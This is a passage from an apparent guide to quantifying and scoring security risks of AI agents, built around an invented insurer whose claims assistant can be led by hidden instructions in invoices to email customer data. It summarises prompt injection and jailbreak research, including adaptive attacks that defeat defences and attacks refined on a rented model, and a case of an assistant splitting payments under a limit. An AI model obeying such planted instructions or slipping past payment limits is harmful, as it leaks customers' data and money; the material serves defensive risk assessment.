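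Automated tools can make the problem worse by finding variations of the same attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two such tools on a small model. One found 7,132 working attacks across 560 tasks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods they hadn't been trained on. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the first tool mostly found new wordings for a few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose ones that simple attacks could break, but the pattern appeared in three of their four experiments.

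Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a correction in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 jailbreak attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many of the requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts each. When they applied the simple formula to each request's own observed rate, their predictions were 12 percentage points too low on average and never too high. A request that had failed 100 times got an estimated rate of zero, so the formula predicted that it would always fail.

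Their alternative treats the requests' success rates as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has a parameter *α*, which the researchers estimate from the spread of results. If *A*(*n*) is the share of requests that work at least once in *n* attempts, then for a larger number *N*:

*A*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *A*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

This reduced the average error to 1.7 points. The Opus 4.5 figures above correspond to an *α* of about 0.25 between ten and a hundred attempts. At that value, making ten times as many attempts still leaves 56% of the previously unbroken goals unbroken. Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on two older models, so nobody should copy their values of *α* for an email assistant. But the insurer can use the method if its testers try enough different invoices and repeat each one several times.

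### Attackers who adapt

The testers used a fixed set of 400 invoices, whereas a real attacker can study which attacks fail and change them. To find out how much this matters, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and modified the best ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

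The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, a defence that marks parts of the input so that the model can tell instructions from data, let through as little as 1% of standard attacks, but an adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. A campaign of 50 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success if each attempt worked 1% of the time, whereas an attacker with a 95% success rate would need one or two emails. The human participants together succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

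These rates are a worst case, not a forecast. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in attacks on filters that detect injections, the search program had access to the filter's confidence score. Someone emailing the insurer would see a reply at most. Defenses also seem to have improved since then. The researchers in the Help Net Security article built their own training method, and attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks.

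However, an attacker can rent a similar model and refine an invoice in private, without practising on the insurer. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked once against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers ran them again. So the insurer's 1.5% applies to an attacker who is still searching for an invoice that works. Once an attacker has one, its success rate could be 50%, which makes an estimate of one loss per campaign harder to defend.

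### Estimating rates too low to count

Some failures are so rare that 400 attempts will almost certainly miss them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once and always chose the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

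Few companies can afford 10,000 attempts per request. Angell and colleagues propose a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal state so that it misbehaves more often, draw answers from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. If *P* is the original model's probability of giving an answer and *Q* is the altered model's, each harmful answer counts as *P*/*Q* of a success. For example, an answer that the altered model gives one time in ten and the original gives one time in 10,000 counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The insurer can't alter the internal state of a model it rents, but the model's supplier could.

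*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts. It estimates the chance that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, even when it didn't do so in the test, and uses the ten highest estimates. If *M* is the highest chance to expect among *n* prompts, −ln *M* tends to shrink by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. In an invented example, the worst of 100 invoices works one time in 1,000 and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 100, so −ln *M* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. After two more drops of one third, the worst of 10,000 invoices would work about 5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

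When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is precise enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to choose between controls with similar effects. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts and that nobody adapts. It therefore suits accidents, such as an ordinary email that leads the assistant to attach the wrong file, better than attacks by a determined thief.

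### How often anyone attacks

None of these tests measures how many campaigns the insurer will face, so the estimate of two a year is mostly a judgement. Attackers are active. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by Ox Security, a vendor, of 542,207 open-source components. Among the suspicious "skills", which are add-ons that tell an agent how to do a task, 44% contained instructions to send data out. But a count of malicious components doesn't show how many insurers receive malicious invoices.

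The insurer can improve on this judgement by counting planted instructions, as suggested earlier, but one year of records will still leave the rate of campaigns uncertain. If it sees two campaigns and they arrive at random, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is about 0.2 to 7.2 a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected loss could then be between about £10,000 and £307,000. Even if it sees none, the long-run rate could be as high as three a year. The insurer may also miss campaigns that leave no obvious trace, especially successful ones.

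### FAIR and the charge of false precision

The insurer's calculation is a simple case of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money. As *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) explains, FAIR divides risk into the frequency of loss events and their monetary impact. The frequency combines two things: how often a threat acts, and susceptibility, which is the chance that it succeeds. For R-07 these are two campaigns a year and 53%, which give 1.06 loss events a year. *MAGIC* (2022) describes the loss per event as the sum of the direct costs and the costs of other people's reactions, such as a regulator's fine. (It uses the word "vulnerability" for susceptibility, so in that context a vulnerability is a probability and not a weakness.)

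Analysts using FAIR usually enter ranges. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025), which applies FAIR to AI, includes an example with a minimum of 1 threat event, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 10. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the insurer's £85,000.

| Input | Original value | Low and high values | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 0.7% and 3.2% | £47,000 and £129,000 |
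| Attempts per campaign | 50 | 10 and 200 | £22,000 and £152,000 |
| Campaigns per year | 2 | 1 and 10 | £42,000 and £424,000 |
| Loss per success | £80,000 | £40,000 and £160,000 | £42,000 and £170,000 |

Analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation to vary all the inputs together. A program draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the year's loss and repeats this thousands of times. The insurer can then see how often the loss exceeds, say, £200,000, which is more useful than an average for deciding how much insurance to buy.

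The success rate comes from a test, but the number of campaigns is someone's opinion, so multiplying the two produces a figure that looks more precise than it is. A manager who wanted a smaller risk could simply assume fewer campaigns. *Resilient Cloud cluster with DevSecOps security model* (2024) criticizes FAIR because its results can span a factor of ten, which is inconvenient for companies that need a single value. But if nobody knows how often attackers will try, a narrow range would be wrong.

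The objection is fair when someone reports £85,000 without the range or the assumptions. It is a weaker argument for going back to a score of 2 out of 5, because the workshop also had to guess how often people would attack and didn't record its guess. If the insurer writes down "two campaigns of 50 attempts", someone can check it against the mail logs a year later and correct it.

OpenAI has shown how such a check can work for ordinary misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues took users' past conversations, had a new model write the next reply in each, and counted how often 20 types of misbehaviour appeared. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from after its release. Across three releases, two of which they analysed in hindsight, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor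 of 21. Assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially. OpenAI could measure these errors because it had predicted numerical rates that it could compare with the real ones.

The insurer will have far less data, since it may go years without a leak. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's method loses resolution for very rare events. The insurer can check the number of campaigns and attempts fairly soon, but the £80,000 figure may remain an estimate until a leak occurs.

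Some decisions don't depend on the weakest estimate, which is how often attacks will occur. Limiting outgoing mail cuts the expected loss to a sixteenth however many campaigns arrive, while halving the success rate at best halves it, so the insurer can prefer the mail limit without that estimate. It needs only a rough estimate to decide whether the limit is worth its cost. The limit saves about £40,000 per campaign, so a manager only has to judge whether there will be enough campaigns to cover the cost.

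FAIR also leaves out non-financial harm, a limitation that *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) criticises. If the assistant sends a claimant's medical history to a stranger, the £80,000 includes the letter of apology and perhaps a fine, but the claimant's distress counts only if it leads to compensation. The insurer should describe that harm in words beside the estimate, because a control that looks too expensive at £40,000 per campaign may still be worth having to protect customers.

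## Scoring and ranking findings

To estimate the expected loss for R-07, the insurer sent 400 test invoices and made several assumptions about attackers. It can't do this for every finding. One scan may list hundreds of known flaws, and somebody has to decide which to look at first. Most security teams sort the list by severity score, since an assessor can work out the score from a description of the flaw without running any attacks.

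### What CVSS measures

CVSS, the standard severity score, has four bands: Low (below 4.0), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above). To get a score, an assessor answers multiple-choice questions about the flaw. Some are about how easy an attack is, such as whether it works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to do something. Others are about the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in connected systems.

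The newest version, 4.0, looks up a score for each flaw instead of simply adding up points. OWASP explains that experts grouped similar combinations of answers and judged how severe each group was. The calculator starts with the score of the flaw's group and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst case in that group.

A CVSS score is an expert judgement of how severe a kind of flaw is. It isn't a measure of risk, because the base score leaves out how often attacks happen and how much the data exposed by the flaw are worth. CVSS has optional questions about known exploits and the importance of the affected system. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database leaves out the answers because they depend on the organisation and the date. A company that answers the questions itself still gets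 a number between 0 and 10, which it can't convert into pounds or a yearly probability.

CVSS fits many AI weaknesses badly. An assessor can rate the complexity of an attack only as low or high, so a malicious invoice that works 1.5% of the time may get the same score as one that works 95% of the time. The score also describes a flaw in a product, whereas most of the harm in R-07 comes from permissions that one insurer gave its assistant. If the assessor takes those permissions into account, the score will be out of date as soon as somebody changes them. CVSS also has no place for some harms. If the assistant handled claims from people with foreign names less generously, the assessor would have no impact to enter, because no data would have leaked, nobody would have tampered with a file, and the service would have stayed up.

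### Four systems on the same 600 flaws

A company might use several scores to offset the weaknesses of any one. Koscinski and colleagues tested how well four public systems agree on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed on its monthly patch days from April to July 2024. The first system was CVSS. The second, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), forecasts the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. The third, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), is a decision tree that leads to a recommended action. The fourth, the Exploitability Index, is a machine-learning model that estimates the likelihood of exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history.

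The researchers divided each scale into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two systems choose the same band beyond what chance would produce. If *a* is the observed share of agreements and *c* is the share to expect by chance:

*κ* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of scoring systems. Only 5 vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. The CVSS "top 20" contained 198 vulnerabilities because so many tied with the one in 20th place.

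These kappas probably exaggerate the disagreement. EPSS gives most vulnerabilities a probability close to zero, while CVSS gives most of them a score in the upper half of its scale. The two could rank all 600 vulnerabilities in the same order and still almost never put one in the same band. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and Koscinski and colleagues found a weak to moderate one between CVSS and EPSS. Some disagreement is also expected because CVSS measures harm while EPSS forecasts attacks. But these differences don't easily explain the small overlap in the top 100, since ties should have made it larger.

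The researchers also compared the scores with known attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and 13 of the 600 were in it. CVSS gave 12 of these a score of at least 7.0. EPSS gave nine of them a probability below 10% and hadn't scored another three. The researchers then checked all 1,226 vulnerabilities in the catalogue and found that only 19.9% had an EPSS probability of 50% or higher at any monthly check before CISA listed them. They concluded that EPSS is not a reliable predictor on its own.

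That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. CVSS caught most of the exploited vulnerabilities partly because it gave more than half of all 600 a score that high. And a forecast of 5% isn't wrong just because the event happened. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, all with low forecasts. To test EPSS properly, one would have to take all the vulnerabilities with a given forecast, including those nobody attacked, and count how many were exploited.

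All 600 flaws were in one company's published software, so the study can't show how the systems would treat a weakness like R-07. Two of the systems couldn't have scored R-07 because it has no CVE entry.

### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to adapt CVSS to agents. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which the project announced on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection in a reporting tool becomes much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

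The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. OWASP does not allow version 3.1 scores, which is inconvenient because version 3 is still the most widely used. The table's last column gives invented ratings for the claims assistant and the invoice attack.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only where little is at stake | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
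| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain language for questions and searches | Plain language directly drives actions | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely with weak limits | 0.5 |
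| Opacity | Full record of its decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

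The ratings for the claims assistant add up to 4.5. The assessor uses the sum to calculate an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1.0 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody has shown an exploit. The default is 0.97, on the grounds that a demonstrated prompt injection is usually plain text that anyone can reuse. The final score also takes account of controls:

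AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A control counts as strong only if it works reliably under real conditions and somebody has validated it, so one that nobody has tested against an attacker is partial at best. OWASP rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same four bands as CVSS.

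One of OWASP's own examples involves an attacker who uses prompt injection to shift the goal of a long-running online assistant little by little, until it gives inaccurate answers without triggering any alarm. The CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP rates six factors at 1 (language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification) and autonomy at 0.5, which makes 6.5:

AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

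AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.0 = 7.1

The finding goes from Low to High, and more than two-thirds of its score comes from the uplift. In such cases, OWASP advises limiting the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw. But the High result depends on a debatable rating of 1 for self-modification. OWASP gives that rating because the assistant's goal changes, although in its table that rating is only for agents that can change their tools or run code. A rating of 0.5 would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium.

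For the invoice attack on the claims assistant, the insurer assumes a CVSS score of 7.0, another invented figure. The testers have a working attack, so the threat multiplier is 0.97, and nothing restricts outgoing email, so the mitigation factor is 1.0:

AARS = (10 − 7.0) × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.31

AIVSS = (7.0 + 1.31) × 1.0 = 8.3

The finding is High on both scales. A stricter assessor might rate tools and non-determinism at 1, but this would raise the score only to 8.6.

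### What a control does to the score

Without mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. If *u* is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, then:

AIVSS = (1 − *u*) × CVSS + 10*u*

For the claims assistant, *u* is about 0.44, so every unmitigated finding with the same ratings moves 44% of the way from its CVSS score to 10. Even a trivial flaw would score at least 4.4, which is Medium. A team that already has too many urgent findings would end up with more. Scores also bunch toward the top in OWASP's ten examples, where three findings are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low under CVSS, but seven are Critical and three High under AIVSS.

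The weighting also determines how much a control lowers the score. Suppose a clerk has to approve every email before it is sent. This could stop nearly every leak if the clerks read carefully. It reduces the assistant's autonomy from 1 to 0 and the factor sum to 3.5, but the score falls only from 8.3 to 8.0. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, the same change would lower the score by less than 0.1.

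If the insurer leaves autonomy at 1 and claims partial mitigation instead, the score falls to 6.9 and the finding moves from High to Medium. Almost any control with some effect could qualify, including a filter nobody has tried to bypass. A manager who wanted a lower score would therefore gain more by describing an existing filter as partial mitigation than by hiring clerks. The new band also depends on the rating for tools. If the assessor raised that rating to 1, the score with partial mitigation would be 7.0 and the finding would be High again.

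OWASP's "baseline risk floor", the CVSS score, is a minimum for the AIVSS score only when the mitigation factor is 1.0. A finding can score at most 10 before mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation, so a strongly mitigated flaw with a CVSS score above 6.7 will always have a lower AIVSS score. OWASP's first example, an agent that an attacker uses to infect internal systems, has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. With strong mitigation, its AIVSS score would be 6.6, which is Medium.

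Lowering the score for a control that works can be reasonable, but all strong controls get the same reduction. By the earlier estimate, limiting the assistant's email to registered addresses would cut the expected loss for R-07 to about a sixteenth. A control that halved the loss might also count as strong, and either control would lower the score from 8.3 to 5.6.

It isn't obvious where human approval belongs in this calculation. The table of factors requires an autonomy rating of 0 when a person approves every action. Approval is also a control, so the insurer could claim mitigation for it. The insurer could also change the CVSS score, since an attack that needs a clerk's approval depends on somebody other than the attacker. The previous version of AIVSS, v0.5, recommended reflecting existing controls through the CVSS environmental metrics, which adjust the base answers to one organisation's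 circumstances. An insurer that used all three methods would count the same control three times.

The best solution is probably to leave the CVSS score unchanged, so that it describes the attack without the insurer's control. The insurer should set autonomy to 0, as the table requires, and claim mitigation only if a test shows that the clerks catch malicious emails. The testers could mix malicious emails into an ordinary day's work and count how many the clerks approve. A clerk with 300 emails to get through may approve nearly all of them. If the clerks catch enough for their approval to count as strong mitigation, the score will be 5.4. This credits approval twice, but the credit for autonomy is too small to matter much.

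Neither CVSS nor AIVSS uses the attack success rate, so the invoice attack scores 8.3 whether it works 1.5% or 50% of the time. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction every time can even get a lower rating for non-determinism than one that obeys it unpredictably, although the attack is more likely to succeed. OWASP recognises that agents call for thinking in probabilities, but the formula doesn't account for them.

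### The earlier formula and OWASP's warnings

Version 0.5 used a simpler calculation, in which AARS was just the sum of the ten factors:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier

OWASP justified the equal weights with the principle that the technical flaw and the agent around it matter equally. If the claims assistant's factor sum were again 4.5, the invoice attack would score (7.0 + 4.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 5.6. The same finding would be Medium under v0.5 and High under v0.8, without any change to the assistant. The comparison is approximate because v0.5 had a factor for planning where v0.8 has one for language.

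The old averaging formula made dangerous flaws in fairly simple agents look moderate. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 2 would have scored only 5.5. The new formula corrects this when there is no mitigation. But human approval counted for more under the old formula, lowering the score by about 0.5 regardless of the CVSS score.

OWASP's examples can't show which formula is better. In v0.5, the factor ratings were "adjusted to align with the specified risk ranking", so the scores match an order the project had already chosen. The v0.8 examples include a written reason for each rating, but OWASP doesn't compare the results with actual losses or attacks.

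OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 needn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat findings in the same band as equally urgent, such as those scoring 9.4 and 9.7. The difference between 6.8 and 7.2 still matters because it crosses a band boundary.

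This is sensible advice about reading the scores, but the formula for calculating them subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder by a sum of ratings, which makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. The rule about boundaries also makes small differences matter a lot near 7.0, where the claims assistant's score with partial mitigation falls.

The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, is also provisional. OWASP set it by consensus among the system's designers and intends to revise it when companies report how well their controls work. For now, an insurer that uses AIVSS should record the version, the ten ratings and the reason for the mitigation factor alongside the score. The insurer could then recalculate old scores if the weights change, and tell whether a score fell because of a new control or a changed formula.

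### Decision trees, forecasts and lists of attacks

SSVC gives a recommended action in place of a number. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, describe the version that CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University. An analyst answers four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability, or is there a public demonstration?
2. Can an attacker automate the attack?
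3. Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the system or its information?
4. How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for a supervisor's attention and a faster fix. "Act" calls for senior managers' attention and a fix as soon as possible.

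The questions suit R-07 fairly well. They don't require a CVE identifier, and the fourth draws on what the insurer knows about its customers. An attacker can easily automate sending invoices, and the method is publicly known. But the tree has no question about how often an attack works, and the outcomes assume a fix exists. If the only fix is to remove the assistant's access to email, somebody still has to weigh the risk against the work the assistant does. Harms such as unfair decisions fit the fourth question but not the third, which is about what an attacker gains.

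SSVC also takes a person's time for every finding. Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether four language models could answer the questions for 384 vulnerabilities. All four tended to overstate the urgency, and three produced more false alarms than correct recommendations. Those models are now out of date, and current ones may well do better. Koscinski and colleagues found that the outcome for the 13 exploited flaws in the Microsoft sample depended heavily on the answer to the fourth question, where they assumed a low, medium or high impact on mission and wellbeing. OWASP is working on its own decision tree for agents, which it intends people to use with AIVSS.

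EPSS takes much less work to use, because the user only has to look up a CVE identifier. Al Haddad and colleagues explain that the EPSS model uses more than 1,000 pieces of data, including social media activity and the development of attack tools. The insurer can get a new forecast every day for the outdated program that opens attachments, but not for R-07 or the many other AI weaknesses that have no CVE identifier.

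EPSS estimates the chance that somebody will exploit the flaw somewhere, not the chance that someone will attack this insurer. If the forecast stayed at 2% for each 30-day period and the periods were independent, the chance of exploitation somewhere within a year would be about 22%. The insurer's own chance would normally be much lower. EPSS also doesn't include the harm, so to estimate its risk the insurer would have to supply both its chance of being a target and the loss.

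CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, rather than forecasting which ones they will use. If the attachment program's flaw is in the catalogue, the insurer has a strong reason to update the program quickly. Its absence would prove little, because CISA can add a flaw only after an attack comes to light. The catalogue also depends on CVE identifiers, so it leaves out the same AI weaknesses.

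### Scores made for AI

Microsoft publishes a severity classification for AI vulnerabilities in its own products. It distinguishes between manipulating a model's individual answers, manipulating the model itself (for example, by poisoning its training data) and extracting information about the model or its training data. The rating depends largely on how the product uses the output and whom it affects. A manipulated answer that only the attacker sees rates lower than one that reaches other users.

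An assessor therefore needs to know what an attacker can change and what happens next, which the insurer's testers already record in their findings. The classes help describe R-07, because an outsider manipulates an answer and a customer suffers, but they are less useful for setting priorities within one company. A vendor deciding which product flaws to fix has no reason to consider how much this insurer's data are worth or which permissions the insurer has granted. A few broad levels also can't separate an attack that works half the time from one that rarely works.

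CORTEX is a more ambitious attempt to combine everything in one score. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities, including 42 incidents of prompt injection and 57 of discriminatory outcomes. They give each group a likelihood from 0 to 5 based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups. Impact also runs from 0 to 5, starting at 4 and changing with evidence from other collections. The two go into the formula:

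*U* = 1 − e^(−*k* × likelihood × impact)

Here *k* sets how steeply the score rises. The assessor then adds five modifiers: the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, the technical exposure, the reach of the deployment and the risk that remains after safeguards. A simulation varies the inputs 10,000 times to produce a range.

CORTEX can score findings that CVSS can't, such as discrimination or people's excessive trust in a chatbot. Muhammad and colleagues suggest setting *k* in its formula to 4 or 5 where high risks should stand out. But with *k* = 4 and likelihood and impact on their original scales, even the lowest non-zero pair, 1 and 1, gives a *U* of 0.98 out of 1, so the product of the two must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Even then, increasing the product from 0.2 to 0.4 raises *U* by 0.25, while increasing it from 0.8 to 1.0 raises *U* by only 0.02. The formula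 therefore separates small risks much better than severe ones, although the paper presents it as a way to amplify severe risks.

The likelihood is a bigger problem for the insurer. It comes from the number of reported incidents worldwide, so every company with a prompt injection finding starts with the same value, and the calculation doesn't include the insurer's own result of 6 successes in 400 attempts. A new type of attack gets a low likelihood because few people have reported it. The simulation varies likelihood by only 10% in either direction, but the insurer's success rate alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.2%, so the resulting range will look much more certain than it should.

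### Three findings in three orders

The insurer can now compare three findings on the claims assistant (all figures are invented). The first is the hidden instruction in an invoice. The second is the known flaw in the program that opens attachments, which would let an attacker take over the server. The program runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should contain such an attack, but nobody has tested whether it does. The third comes from the payment tests, in which the assistant approved several payments on one claim, each just under the £500 limit.

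| Finding | CVSS | AIVSS | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the attachment program | 9.0 (first) | 7.6 (second) | £12,000 (third) |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | 7.0 (second) | 8.3 (first) | £85,000 (first) |
| Repeated payments under £500 | 5.3 (third) | 7.4 (third) | £30,000 (second) |

The attachment program ranks first under CVSS because taking over a server is about the worst thing an attacker can do to it. The base score doesn't account for the sandbox or for how likely the attack is. The payments rank last because each one does little technical damage.

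The invoice finding moves to the top under AIVSS mainly because the sandbox lowers the attachment flaw's score. The attachment flaw has little to do with the agent's capabilities, so the assessor gives it a factor sum of only 2. Its score would be 9.2, but the assessor counts the untested sandbox as partial mitigation, which reduces the score to 7.6. Without that credit, the attachment flaw would rank first again. The payments finding has the same factor sum as the invoice finding, 4.5, and gets no credit for mitigation because the testers got around the limit. Its score rises the most of the three because its CVSS score leaves the most room for an increase.

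Under OWASP's rule, the insurer should treat all three findings as equally urgent, rather than rank them by score, because their scores are all in the High band. CVSS does separate the findings into three bands, but not in order of likely cost.

Expected loss takes into account how often each event happens. The insurer estimates a 2% chance each year that somebody takes over the server, which would cost £600,000. It expects 30 claimants a year to get about £1,000 too much each through repeated payments. These small frauds add up because they are easy and many people have a motive to try them, but neither severity score accounts for ease or motive. The invoice finding ranks first because the insurer expects two campaigns a year, each with about an even chance of success.

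This order is also uncertain. The attachment program would be the most expensive of the three if the chance of a server takeover were above about 14%. The invoice would drop to second place, at about £21,000, if there were only one invoice campaign every two years. But unlike with an AIVSS score of 7.6, the insurer can see which assumptions would change the order and look for evidence about them, such as an EPSS forecast for the attachment program or a count of suspicious payments on past claims.

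The insurer should therefore use severity scores for the first sort of a long scan report when it has no better information and most findings are ordinary software flaws. It should then estimate the loss for the findings near the top and for any finding that could expose customers' data or money, even one with a low score or none. It doesn't have to make repairs in order of estimated loss. Updating the attachment program may take an afternoon, so there is no reason to delay it until the insurer has redesigned how the assistant sends email.

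## Entering findings in the risk register

Updating the attachment program would close one finding, but every risk in the insurer's register would stay open. The insurer can close a finding once someone has fixed the weakness and checked the fix. A risk is an event that may still happen, perhaps by a route nobody has tested. The insurer therefore needs separate lists of findings and risks, and a record of which findings relate to which risks.

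### Linking findings to risks

Several findings can be relevant to one risk. For example, the hidden instruction, the broad search and the unrestricted email are all relevant to R-07. A finding can also be relevant to more than one risk, since a hidden instruction that gets the assistant to send a file might also get it to approve a payment.

A linking table handles both cases because each row pairs one finding with one risk. The example below is for the claims assistant, and its contents are invented.

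| Finding | Risk | What the finding affects |
|---|---|---|
| F-01: hidden instruction in an invoice works | R-07: customer data leaves the company through the assistant | Likelihood |
| F-01: hidden instruction in an invoice works | R-11: the assistant makes payments it shouldn't | Likelihood, though nobody has tried it with a payment |
| F-02: search opens every customer's file | R-07 | Impact |
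| F-03: email goes to any address without approval | R-07 | Likelihood and impact |
| F-04: attachment program is out of date | R-15: an attacker takes over the claims server | Likelihood |
| F-05: repeated payments under £500 go through | R-11 | Likelihood and impact |

If a developer narrows the search, the insurer can look up F-02 and see that R-07 needs a new impact estimate. If a director asks why R-07 has its current score, the insurer can look it up and see the three findings behind it. The insurer can also use missing rows to identify unlisted findings and untested risks.

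Someone who took over the server could also steal customer files, so the insurer could arguably link F-04 to R-07 as well. It counts that loss under R-15 because R-07 covers only data that leaves through the assistant. Either choice would work as long as the loss isn't counted under both.

Pasting every finding straight into the register would take less work, but it would create many rows for the same weakness. Suppose the outdated program runs on 40 servers and the testers logged each of 20 invoice versions separately. The register would gain 60 rows for two weaknesses. Somebody would have to make up a likelihood and an impact for each row, since one version of an invoice has no yearly loss of its own. If all 20 invoice rows carried the £85,000 estimate for R-07, they would add up to £1.7 million. A director looking for the company's main risks would have to read through all these rows and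 would probably give up.

NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) advises risk managers to remove from the register any vulnerabilities, exploits and assessment findings that people have listed as risks, after discussing them with the register's owner. The findings still need their own list. US federal agencies must keep such a list, called a plan of action and milestones, for each system. Quinn and colleagues describe it as recording the tasks, the resources they need and their completion dates. A smaller company could keep its list in the software its engineers already use to track repairs.

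### The fields of a NIST register

NIST's report on staging risks belongs to the IR 8286 series, which consists of a main report by Quinn and colleagues and four companions. The current revision of the main report dates from December 2025 and replaces one from October 2020. The twelve fields of its register template are:

- an identifier, a priority, a description of the scenario and a category
- the current likelihood, the current impact and an exposure rating that combines them
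- the type of treatment, its cost and a description of it
- the risk's owner and its status

The template has no field for evidence, test dates, model versions or confidence. Quinn and colleagues put such details in a separate risk detail record, which holds the assumptions, the people involved, the schedule and the treatment plans. This keeps the register short enough to read. But for an AI system, the test date and model version should probably be in the register itself, because a supplier's update can make the score out of date, and readers should be able to notice this without opening a second document.

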